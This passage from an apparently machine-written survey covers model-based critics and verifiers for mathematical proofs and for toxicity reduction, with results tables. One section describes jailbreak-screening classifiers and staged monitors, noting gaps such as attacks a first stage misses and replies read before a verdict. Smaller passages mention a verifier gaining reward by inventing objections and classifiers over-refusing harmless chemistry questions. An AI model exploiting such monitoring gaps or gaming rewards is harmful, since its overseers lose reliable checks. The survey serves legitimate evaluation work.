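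The researchers then trained the critic further with reinforcement learning. The critic earned 1 point for a correct verdict. When it correctly flagged a wrong solution, the generator wrote eight revisions based on the critique, and the critic also earned the fraction of a point equal to the share that were correct. It earned 1.375 points for a critique that led to three correct revisions, and 1 point for a vague critique that led to none. Because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, the researchers trained the critic on verdicts alone for 600 steps before adding the revision reward.

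In the table, each generator has a critic trained from the same model. The votes use 64 solutions per problem on AIME and 16 on OlympiadBench. The filtered vote leaves out solutions the critic rejected.

| Generator | Test | Single pass | After critique and revision | Majority vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | AIME 2025 | 14.4% | 21.2% | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | OlympiadBench | 45.8% | 55.7% | 53.6% | 59.2% |
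| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 49.1% | 56.3% | 62.0% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | OlympiadBench | 77.7% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 84.7% |

Revision helped in all four cases, but a plain majority vote did better in three of them. The filtered vote did best every time, but it also used the most computation because the DeepSeek-based critic's critiques had grown to about 8,000 tokens each. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so its 6-point gain from filtering is about two problems.

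Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts. On AIME 2025, accuracy after revision was 21.2% when the Qwen critic trained with the revision reward and 19.6% when it trained for the same number of steps without it. For the DeepSeek-based critic, the revision stage changed accuracy after revision by between −0.7 and +1.2 points. Both critics became better at locating errors, although they trained without step labels. On ProcessBench, the average score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 for the Qwen model and from 68.8 to 77.1 for the DeepSeek one.

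### Proofs, where there is no answer to match

A proof problem has no final answer to compare with a key, so the verifier has to judge the argument itself. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and then score the proof, rewarding it for scores close to the mathematicians'.

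A verifier can earn this reward by correctly giving a flawed proof a low score while inventing the objections. The researchers therefore used expert ratings of critiques to train a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to check whether the objections are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with a critique rated 0.5 earned only half the reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings and the first verifier was trained to raise them, so they are weak evidence that experts would see the same improvement.

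For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Repeated checks can expose subtle flaws. If each independent check missed a flaw 90% of the time, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. In practice, checks by one model will miss some of the same flaws. Repeated checks also make it more likely that an invented objection will block a sound proof. If each check wrongly rejected a sound proof just 2% of the time, that proof would pass all 64 only 27% of the time.

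Human experts graded the best proofs and judged that the model had fully solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, 4 of 6 from China's 2024 national olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that the checks distinguished sound proofs from flawed ones, but 24 problems are too few to estimate how often they accept a flawed proof.

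### Model graders compared with experts

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both models accepted 90% of correct proofs, they would also have accepted about 37% and 15% of flawed proofs, respectively.

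The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate averaged 13.3 percentage points higher than the larger models' rate, while the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a smaller model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap with its own argument and then treated the proof as complete. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar problem. A manual check of 17 cases where a verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed found 10 in which the verifier had accepted a solution that left out an important step.

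One of the prompts that Naik and colleagues tried makes use of this habit by having the model repair the proof and reject the original if the repair was substantial. In their best system, a model judges each proof 12 times, using 8 different prompts, and the proof is accepted if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are positive. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one set from 75.5% to 85.2%. Strictness alone was less useful. A prompt requiring step-by-step checking brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, but led them to reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

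Partial credit is harder to judge. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked models to grade them from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and large disagreements count most. Two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. Even with the marking scheme, Gemini 3 Pro gave on average 1.4 points too many, while DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 0.6 too few. Having Gemini argue for each possible grade and then judge the arguments raised its agreement from 0.45 to 0.63. Because people planted the errors, the results may differ for mistakes that models make themselves.

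Some studies show how many wrong solutions verifiers accept. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of university-level proofs, while human graders passed 67.7%. If both figures cover the same proofs, the model must have accepted at least 70% of the wrong ones. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that experts agreed with a model judge on 67% to 83% of the research-level proofs it accepted, but that rate also depends on how many of the proofs were correct.

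The table gives rates from two other works. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews earlier tests of verifiers, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests a system that checks each step of a proof.

| Verifier | Material | Right work accepted | Wrong work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, in *Checking the Checkers* | MATH500 | 83.8% | 33.6% |
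| AceMath-7B-RM, in *Checking the Checkers* | Responses, some deliberately corrupted | 60.8% | 2.0% |
| System in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* | Research-level proofs | 8 of 11 | 0 of 10 |

Acceptance by AceMath-7B-RM multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 30, compared with 2.5 for the language model, but AceMath-7B-RM rejects nearly two-fifths of right answers. Deliberately corrupted answers may also be easier to spot than natural mistakes. On the research-level proofs, ordinary model judges repeatedly accepted invalid proofs that the step-level system caught. However, the test included only ten invalid proofs, and a system that accepted a quarter of such proofs would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The three valid proofs that the step-level system failed to pass relied on unstated conventions that specialists take for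 granted.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The claim and the proof must be in Lean's own formal language, so a language model usually has to translate them first. If the translation changes "every" to "some", Lean may certify a correct proof of a weaker claim. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system in which another model compares the translated statement with the original, so the overall guarantee depends on that model's judgement. *FaithSieve* (2026) adds that a check of one step must test the inference the written proof makes there.

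Models can judge translations inconsistently. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of translated statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one and rejected the other. In nine pairs, the two statements were provably equivalent in Lean. The statements in one pair were identical, yet GPT-5.2 scored one copy 10 and the other 2.

Failure to produce a Lean proof doesn't show that the original argument was wrong either. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out that the translation may fail, or the search for a proof may run out of time on a true statement. Such failures may help explain the errors of *LeanSide* (2026), a Lean-based system tested against expert verdicts on 137 proofs written in ordinary language. It accepted few wrong or incomplete proofs. But of 56 fully correct proofs, it marked 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete, so it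 accepted only 73%.

### Outside mathematics

The process verifier that Lightman and colleagues trained on maths also helped with recent school science exams. It chose among 100 solutions per question and got 80.0% of 60 chemistry questions right, compared with 71.7% for majority voting and 68.9% for the outcome verifier. On 45 physics questions, the figures were 86.7%, 82.2% and 77.8%. Its lead over voting was about five questions in chemistry and two in physics.

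Tang and colleagues tested their maths-trained critics on programming and on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. With the DeepSeek-based model, revision raised the share of programming problems solved from 51.0% to 54.1%, and filtering raised majority-vote accuracy on GPQA from 61.6% to 65.1%. Revision alone raised GPQA accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%. Like the exam results, these scores measure correct answers or working programs, so they do not show whether the reasoning became sounder.

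Labelling individual steps is harder outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model acts in many steps, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate this from the final outcome. The resulting labels can reward a bad step that happened to end well, as can labels based on sampled continuations in maths.

None of these experiments covers legal or everyday argument, and Tang and colleagues say that commonsense reasoning and specialised professional work still need thorough study. Such arguments often leave premises unstated, and experts may disagree about whether a step is valid. Even in mathematics, the first three experts agreed on the earliest error in only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions kept in ProcessBench. A similar test for legal reasoning would need lawyers to mark the first unsound step in each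 argument, and a rule for cases where they disagree.

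## Do critics and filters reduce toxic output?

Whether a sentence is abusive is a matter of judgement, so experiments on toxic text have no answer key. Most use Perspective API, which automatically scores toxicity from 0 to 1. A second model can lower toxicity by steering the generator's choice of each word, by criticising the finished text so that the generator rewrites it, or by blocking the text.

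### Measuring the worst of 25 continuations

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the usual test, *RealToxicityPrompts*, from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. To include enough toxic sentences, which are rare online, they took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. The resulting 100,000 prompts average about 12 tokens (words or parts of words). About 77,000 are non-toxic, meaning they score no more than 0.5. Later experiments mostly use these to measure how often a model produces toxic text without a toxic prompt.

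The generator continues each prompt 25 times, and two measures summarise the scores:

- Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

GPT-3, a 2020 model, had an average maximum toxicity score of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50% on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 87%.

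A toxicity probability of 50% means that half of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. This would happen if every continuation had just a 2.7% chance of being toxic. GPT-3's average rate must have been somewhat higher because some prompts are riskier than others, but most of its continuations could still have been harmless.

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of the test, also reports average toxicity, the mean score of all continuations. The mean can be far below the maximum. If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.60, the maximum is 0.60 and the mean is 0.07. A developer has reason to care about both, since a product that writes millions of messages will produce rare failures many times. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, argues that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

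The maximum also depends on how many continuations the researchers draw. Gehman and colleagues tested PPLM, an early method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the generator's internal state as it writes. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability of GPT-2, a 2019 model, was 48% without PPLM and 17% with it. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for GPT-2 alone, so the researchers drew only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM. If all prompts were equally risky, GPT-2 alone would have scored about 23% with 10 continuations, so most of the apparent improvement would come from drawing fewer continuations. When other researchers later tried PPLM on a larger GPT-2 with a retrained classifier, the toxicity probability fell only from 52.0% to 51.8%.

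The simplest defence, blocking GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of slurs and swear words, lowered its toxicity probability only from 48% to 43%. A sentence can be threatening or demeaning without containing a listed word. Further training on non-toxic web text lowered the probability to 23%.

### Steering word by word

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) used a small language model to guide a larger one. The small model was trained on online comments, each preceded by a label marking it as toxic or non-toxic, so it can give every possible next word two probabilities, one for each label. Suppose the text so far is neutral and a word has a probability of 2% under the non-toxic label and 8% under the toxic one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the text is non-toxic if it continues with that word is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. The system multiplies the larger model's probability for the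 word by this figure raised to a power, which makes the word less likely. The formula also adjusts for the length of the text.

An ordinary classifier would have to reread the text with each candidate word added, for a vocabulary of more than 20,000 entries. The guide covers the whole vocabulary in two passes. The largest GPT-2 took 0.095 seconds per token with a 345-million-parameter guide, 0.060 seconds without one, and 3.1 seconds with PPLM. Human raters scored 100 samples from each version for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average was 1.45 without the guide and 1.17 with it. Ratings of linguistic quality did not fall.

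Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two guides. They trained an "expert" on 1.4 million non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on 160,000 toxic ones. If *P* is the generator's probability for a word, and *P*⁺ and *P*⁻ are those of the expert and the anti-expert, the new probability is proportional to

*P* × (*P*⁺/*P*⁻)^α

where α sets the strength of the steering. The researchers used α = 2. Their example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where continuing with "her" is more likely to lead to violence than continuing with "his". Suppose that the generator gives "her" a probability of 30% and "his" 20%, the expert gives them 10% and 20%, and the anti-expert 20% and 10%. The ratio is then 0.5 for "her" and 2 for "his". Squaring the ratios and multiplying gives 7.5 for "her" and 80 for "his", so "his" becomes about 11 times as likely as "her".

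The table shows results for GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, and a lower figure usually means more fluent text.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert writing alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
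| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, both guides | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert alone was little better than GPT-2, even though it was further trained only on non-toxic comments. Most of the benefit came from the anti-expert, but adding the expert lowered toxicity further and made the text more fluent. Both models were trained on online comments, so features typical of comments in general roughly cancel out in the ratio, leaving the difference between toxic and non-toxic ones.

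The guides could be small and needed few training examples. The smallest pair gave a toxicity probability of 11.8%, slightly lower than the largest pair's. When the training data was cut to about 650 comments, average maximum toxicity was still about as low as with GeDi. The guides also reduced the toxicity probability of Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model, from 51.5% to 11.1%.

Human raters noticed less of a difference than the automatic scores indicated. Liu and colleagues showed raters 240 random pairs of continuations, one from GPT-2 and one from DExperts. The raters judged the DExperts text less toxic 10% more often than the reverse. This is compatible with the automatic scores, since only a small share of GPT-2's continuations may be toxic, in which case most random pairs would contain no toxicity to remove.

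Steering requires the generator's probabilities for the next word, which a company may not provide to outsiders. When Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's service, it showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The guide also has to split text into the same tokens as the generator. Because the guide acts before the sentence is complete, it cannot change an earlier word that turns out to be part of an insult.

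### Rewriting after criticism

A critic that evaluates finished text can work without those probabilities. In the toxicity test of CRITIC, Gou and colleagues replaced the search engine with Perspective API, which scores a text for overall toxicity and for six specific problems, such as insults, profanity and attacks on a person's identity. The system turns the highest-scoring problem into a one-sentence critique, for example that the text has "39% toxicity of insult", and the generator writes a new continuation. This process repeats up to four times, stopping once overall toxicity falls below 10%.

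The researchers used 1,000 non-toxic prompts and two OpenAI models from early 2023. In a second version, the generator had to estimate the toxicity scores itself.

| Generator | Source of criticism | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 0.325 | 19.2% | 14.5 |
| ChatGPT | Perspective API | 0.173 | 4.0% | 15.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.339 | 22.3% | 17.3 |
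| text-davinci-003 | None | 0.344 | 21.0% | 14.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | Perspective API | 0.180 | 4.5% | 14.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 0.353 | 22.7% | 15.2 |

With Perspective's scores, the number of prompts that led ChatGPT to at least one toxic continuation fell from 192 to 40, with a small loss of fluency. With ChatGPT's own scores, the number rose to 223. Chance could explain the increase, but there is no sign that self-scoring helped either model. Both versions used the same generator to rewrite the text, so an inability to write politely does not explain the failure. ChatGPT's scores evidently did not help it identify which continuations to change, or how to change them to lower their Perspective scores. Perspective was also used to score the final output, which gives a critic based on Perspective an advantage.

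A system could use Perspective's scores without criticism by discarding a high-scoring continuation and generating another. If every prompt were equally risky, a toxicity probability of 19.2% would mean that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's continuations were toxic, so a second attempt would almost always be acceptable. This would work less well on prompts that often lead to toxic text. Gou and colleagues compared criticism with fresh attempts on factual questions, but in the toxicity test they compared it only with uncorrected models and with earlier methods that required training. The results therefore show that Perspective's scores are useful, but not that the generator needs to receive them as criticism.

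Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, trained a separate model to do the rewriting. Despite the method's name, Self-Correct, the generator does not correct itself. The training has four steps:

1. The generator writes several continuations of each prompt, and Perspective scores them.
2. The system pairs a more toxic continuation with a less toxic one for the same prompt.
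3. A second model, the corrector, learns to turn the first into the second. Pairs appear more often in training if the improvement is large and the two texts are similar, so the corrector learns to change no more than it needs to.
4. The corrector's own rewrites join the pool, and the process repeats.

With GPT-2 Large as both generator and corrector, and up to three corrections, average maximum toxicity on 10,000 non-toxic prompts fell from 0.527 to 0.171, and toxicity probability fell from 52.0% to 2.6%. The corrector needs Perspective only during training. When the system also gave the corrector the most serious problem Perspective flagged in each text, as CRITIC does, the probability fell slightly further, to 2.0%.

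A developer could instead use Perspective's scores to train the generator directly. Welleck and colleagues list two such methods, PPO and Quark, which left GPT-2 with toxicity probabilities of 4.4% and 3.5%. The corrector did better, but it rewrites each answer up to three times, while a retrained generator needs no rewrites. The corrector's main advantage is that it works even when the developer cannot change the generator's weights.

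The corrector trained on GPT-2 Large's text also worked on other generators. Toxicity, apparently on the probability measure, fell from 0.383 to 0.027 for the largest GPT-2, from 0.182 to 0.025 for GPT-3 and from 0.275 to 0.023 for a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The corrected scores are nearly identical although the original scores differ widely. That might mean the corrector removes toxicity equally well from any text, or that it largely replaces the original with its own wording. In the second case, GPT-3 users would be reading GPT-2's prose, and toxicity scores would not measure what was lost.

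The fluency comparison between these methods is unreliable. Welleck and colleagues report a perplexity of 11.3 for GPT-2, while Liu and colleagues report 25.5, yet both papers list 32.6 for PPLM. At least some of the figures in Welleck and colleagues' later table were probably calculated differently. The fairest comparison is between GPT-2 with and without the corrector. Adding the corrector raised perplexity only from 11.3 to 11.8 and made the continuations a little less varied.

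Mousavi and colleagues used WizardLM-13B as the generator and combined feedback from several critics, namely Perspective, two other 13-billion-parameter chatbots (Koala and Vicuna) and WizardLM itself. On 1,700 non-toxic prompts, mean toxicity fell from 0.213 to 0.068. Adding critics helped up to four, then the improvement levelled off.

The N-CRITICS paper also claims that its method beats ChatGPT with CRITIC and the methods that require training. Its table doesn't support this claim, because it compares the paper's own mean scores with other papers' averages of the highest score among 25 continuations. In that table, WizardLM-13B without any critic has a lower score (0.213) than GPT-2 trained with PPO to avoid toxicity (0.218). A fair comparison would generate 25 continuations per prompt with WizardLM-13B and average the highest score from each prompt.

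A low mean was also likely because the system keeps rewriting until toxicity drops below 0.10 or the attempts run out. If most rewrites succeed, the mean will be near or below 0.10. Some outputs could still be highly toxic with a mean of 0.068. For example, the mean would be 0.068 if 3% of the outputs scored 0.90 and the rest averaged 0.042. Some of the drop may also come from the explicit instruction in the rewriting prompt to produce a safe continuation without insults or profanity, rather than from the critics' feedback.

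### Criticism as training data

Rewriting every answer takes a lot of computation, so developers soon used critics to produce training data instead. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without using human labels for harm. The "constitution" was a set of 16 short principles. "Harm" covered toxic language and also dangerous or illegal advice, such as how to break into a neighbour's wifi.

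In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised each answer using a randomly chosen principle, then rewrote it, and did this four times. The researchers trained a new model on the rewrites. A model then compared pairs of the new model's answers and chose the less harmful one. The researchers used these choices and human judgements of helpfulness to train a scoring model, which provided the reward for reinforcement learning. People who compared assistants in conversation found the resulting assistant less harmful than those trained on human feedback alone.

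The researchers also had models rewrite their answers without criticising them first. Writing a critique first improved the rewrites of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but its rewrites were usually less harmful than the original answers. A large model apparently needed only the instruction to remove harmful content. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

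This result seems to conflict with CRITIC, where ChatGPT's own feedback failed to reduce toxicity. Differences in how toxic the first outputs were may explain much of the conflict. Bai and colleagues' generator had not been trained to avoid harm and was answering provocative prompts, so many of its first answers were plainly harmful. In CRITIC, ChatGPT was continuing harmless sentences, and its first continuations were rarely toxic. Bai and colleagues also scored the rewrites with a model trained on human comparisons, while CRITIC used Perspective.

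Each round of rewriting raised harmlessness scores but lowered helpfulness scores. With too much reinforcement learning, the assistant became overly harsh towards harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Blocking harmful messages

RealToxicityPrompts is a poor test of a filter that blocks text. A filter that blocks any output Perspective scores at 0.5 or above would have a toxicity probability of zero by definition, and so would one that blocks all output. Evaluating such a filter requires at least two measurements: the share of harmful messages it blocks and the share of harmless messages it blocks by mistake.

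Developers' recent papers on safety classifiers mostly concern dangerous help and not rude language, so their results do not show how much abuse a filter would stop. They do show what blocking costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard its Claude models. Anthropic wrote a constitution of permitted and forbidden content, had models generate examples from it, and trained one classifier to screen what users send and another to screen what Claude writes. The main test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that summarises Anthropic's results, gives these figures:

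| Anthropic system | Successful jailbreaks | Effect on ordinary use | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | 86% without them, 4.4% with them | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% |
| 2026 system | – | 0.05% of harmless queries refused | About 1% |

The 2025 classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. However, models generated these attacks, and people who adapt to a filter may succeed more often.

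Because harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks, even a refusal rate of 0.38% can mean that most blocked messages are harmless. If a service received a million harmless messages and 100 attacks that would succeed without a filter, the 2025 classifiers would block about 95 of the attacks and 3,800 harmless messages, so only about one blocked message in 40 would be an attack. At the 2026 refusal rate, and assuming the same detection rate, the system would block 500 harmless messages, and about one blocked message in six would be an attack.

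A working chemist could also meet far more refusals than the average suggests. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. *Constitutional Classifiers* attributes these errors mainly to the classifiers' limited grasp of technical material. Larger classifiers with the same resistance to attacks generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions, but using them would require more computation for every message.

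The 2026 system avoids most of that extra computation by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers Claude already computes internally as it processes a conversation, so it adds almost no work. It screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second stage, which combines a probe with a larger classifier that classifies the reply together with the prompt.

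*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, traces this design to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, which quickly discarded regions that clearly contained nothing of interest. If a full check adds 20% to the cost of a message and the first stage passes on 5% of messages, the full check adds only 1% on average. The second stage can also clear harmless messages that the first one flagged, so the first can be oversensitive. But, as when MiniCheck chose sentences for the summary critic, the second stage never checks what the first one misses. If the first stage flags 98% of attacks and the second confirms 95% of those, the system stops 93%.

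According to *Exstill*, Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect attempted cyberattacks, and OpenAI also checks in stages. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner model reasons before giving a verdict, which is slow, so smaller classifiers select what it examines. OpenAI sometimes runs it in parallel with the conversation to avoid delays, in which case a user may read a harmful reply before the verdict.

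## Do lower toxicity scores mean less harmful text?

Gou and colleagues used Perspective API both to guide the rewriting and to grade the result, so their toxicity test is circular. A score that guides the rewriting can fall without the text becoming less offensive. Mousavi and colleagues don't state which tool produced their final average, but it was probably one that had also guided the rewriting.

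### How selection lowers a score

Suppose a system writes five versions of a sentence, and readers would find all five equally offensive. The toxicity classifier makes small errors that depend on the wording, so each version is equally likely to score 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25, for an average of 0.15. The chance that at least one of the five scores 0.05 is 1 − (2/3)^5, or 87%, and the lowest score averages 0.06. Keeping the lowest-scoring version therefore cuts measured toxicity by more than half, although readers would notice no improvement. Stopping at the first score below 0.10, with at most four rewrites, as in CRITIC, gives an average of 0.07. A second classifier with unrelated errors would still score the chosen versions at 0.15 on average.

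Perspective's errors probably don't explain the whole fall in toxicity scores in CRITIC, but the experiment cannot show how much they explain. When ChatGPT estimated toxicity itself instead of using Perspective, the Perspective scores of its outputs did not fall. This could be because ChatGPT is a poor critic, or because much of the fall in the main version came from selecting outputs whose toxicity Perspective underestimated.

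In CRITIC's comparison table, the five results with a toxicity probability below 5% all come from methods that used Perspective's scores to guide rewriting or as a training target. The best of the other methods, DExperts, had 12.8%. The five may well be better methods, and two of them used stronger generators, but they also had the advantage of using the same classifier that was used to evaluate them.

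An independent test needs a classifier that was not used in the criticism, the stopping rule or the training, and preferably one trained on different labels. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on comments published by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, so it may repeat some of Perspective's mistakes. Alternatively, people can rate a sample of the texts without knowing which system wrote them.

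### Where human raters disagreed with the scores

In one test in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with a classifier built on BERT, an older Google language model, and used Perspective only for grading. The system wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that the BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability measured by Perspective fell from 44% to 5%. Toxicity scores can therefore fall sharply even when different classifiers do the filtering and the grading, although both classifiers here had learned from Jigsaw's comments.

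The researchers then collected human ratings of 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three people judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. Average human ratings fell roughly in line with average Perspective scores, so the methods made the text less toxic. This agrees with the smaller human evaluations of GeDi and DExperts.

The disagreement appeared among texts that Perspective scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, human raters considered most of these texts harmless. The table shows how well each classifier's ranking of the texts matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Filtering the training data removed every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, which was 78% of all documents.

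| Version of the model | Match with Perspective | Match with BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No detoxification | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| BERT filter on output | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Perspective filter on training data | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Filtering the training data with Perspective reduced Perspective's agreement with human ratings more than it reduced BERT's, as expected if circularity were the cause. But filtering the output with BERT also reduced Perspective's agreement and left BERT's intact, so circularity cannot be the only cause. The recovery in the last row is hard to interpret because that version produced only three texts in the highest score band.

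A simpler cause is that toxic text becomes rare while the classifier still flags some harmless text. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, of which 100 are toxic, and a classifier flags 80% of the toxic ones and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 80 toxic continuations and 45 harmless ones, so 64% of its flags are right. If detoxification reduces the number of toxic continuations to 10, the classifier flags 8 of them and about 50 harmless ones, so only 14% of its flags are right.

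In this example, the true rate of toxic text falls by 90%, from 10% to 1%, but the flagged share falls by only about half, from 12.5% to 5.8%. Automatic scores can thus understate an improvement as well as overstate one. They also become a poor target for further work, because most of the texts still flagged are harmless. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues doubt that lowering the scores further would make the text any less toxic to human readers.

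Human ratings are also inexact. Agreement between the raters was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. They had trouble rating satire, neutral reports of crime, quoted insults, and rudeness towards hateful groups. A single continuation often lacks the context needed to judge such cases.

### Dialect and mentions of minority groups

Classifiers wrongly flag some people's harmless text more often than others'. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They used a model of word choice to infer whether each tweet was in African American English or in "White-aligned" English. The first classifier wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of the White-aligned ones. The second classifier's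 rates for wrongly calling tweets abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively.

Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem, because the first classifier matched the crowdworkers' labels on 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the White-aligned ones. Its error rates are also measured against those labels, which may carry the same bias. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

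Detoxification methods can pass such errors on to the generator. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured perplexity on harmless tweets before and after detoxifying GPT-2. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets containing minority identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-aligned English without detoxification, and almost 400 times with the strongest GeDi setting they tested. That last figure probably exaggerates the difference a reader would notice, because a few words that steering has made nearly impossible can dominate perplexity.

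Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's. The prompts were the first halves of 100 tweets, half of them in African American English. The crowdworkers found every method's output less toxic than GPT-2's. But when the prompt was in African American English, they preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often as they did for the other prompts. Some of the general loss of quality came from training on online comments and testing on tweets, but this doesn't readily explain the gap between the dialects.

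Scoring errors concentrate on certain topics, and the word "gay" is one example. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, it appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations but 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the researchers filtered the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. Not all of these scores were mistakes. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

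Automatic scores can also suggest a dialect gap that human raters don't find. When the researchers used tweets as prompts for the filtered model, Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively. The levels can't be compared across the two measures, because the automatic one counts the worst of many continuations and the human one is an average. With 100 texts in each group, the human ratings could also have missed a small gap.

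### Why over-blocking is hard to measure

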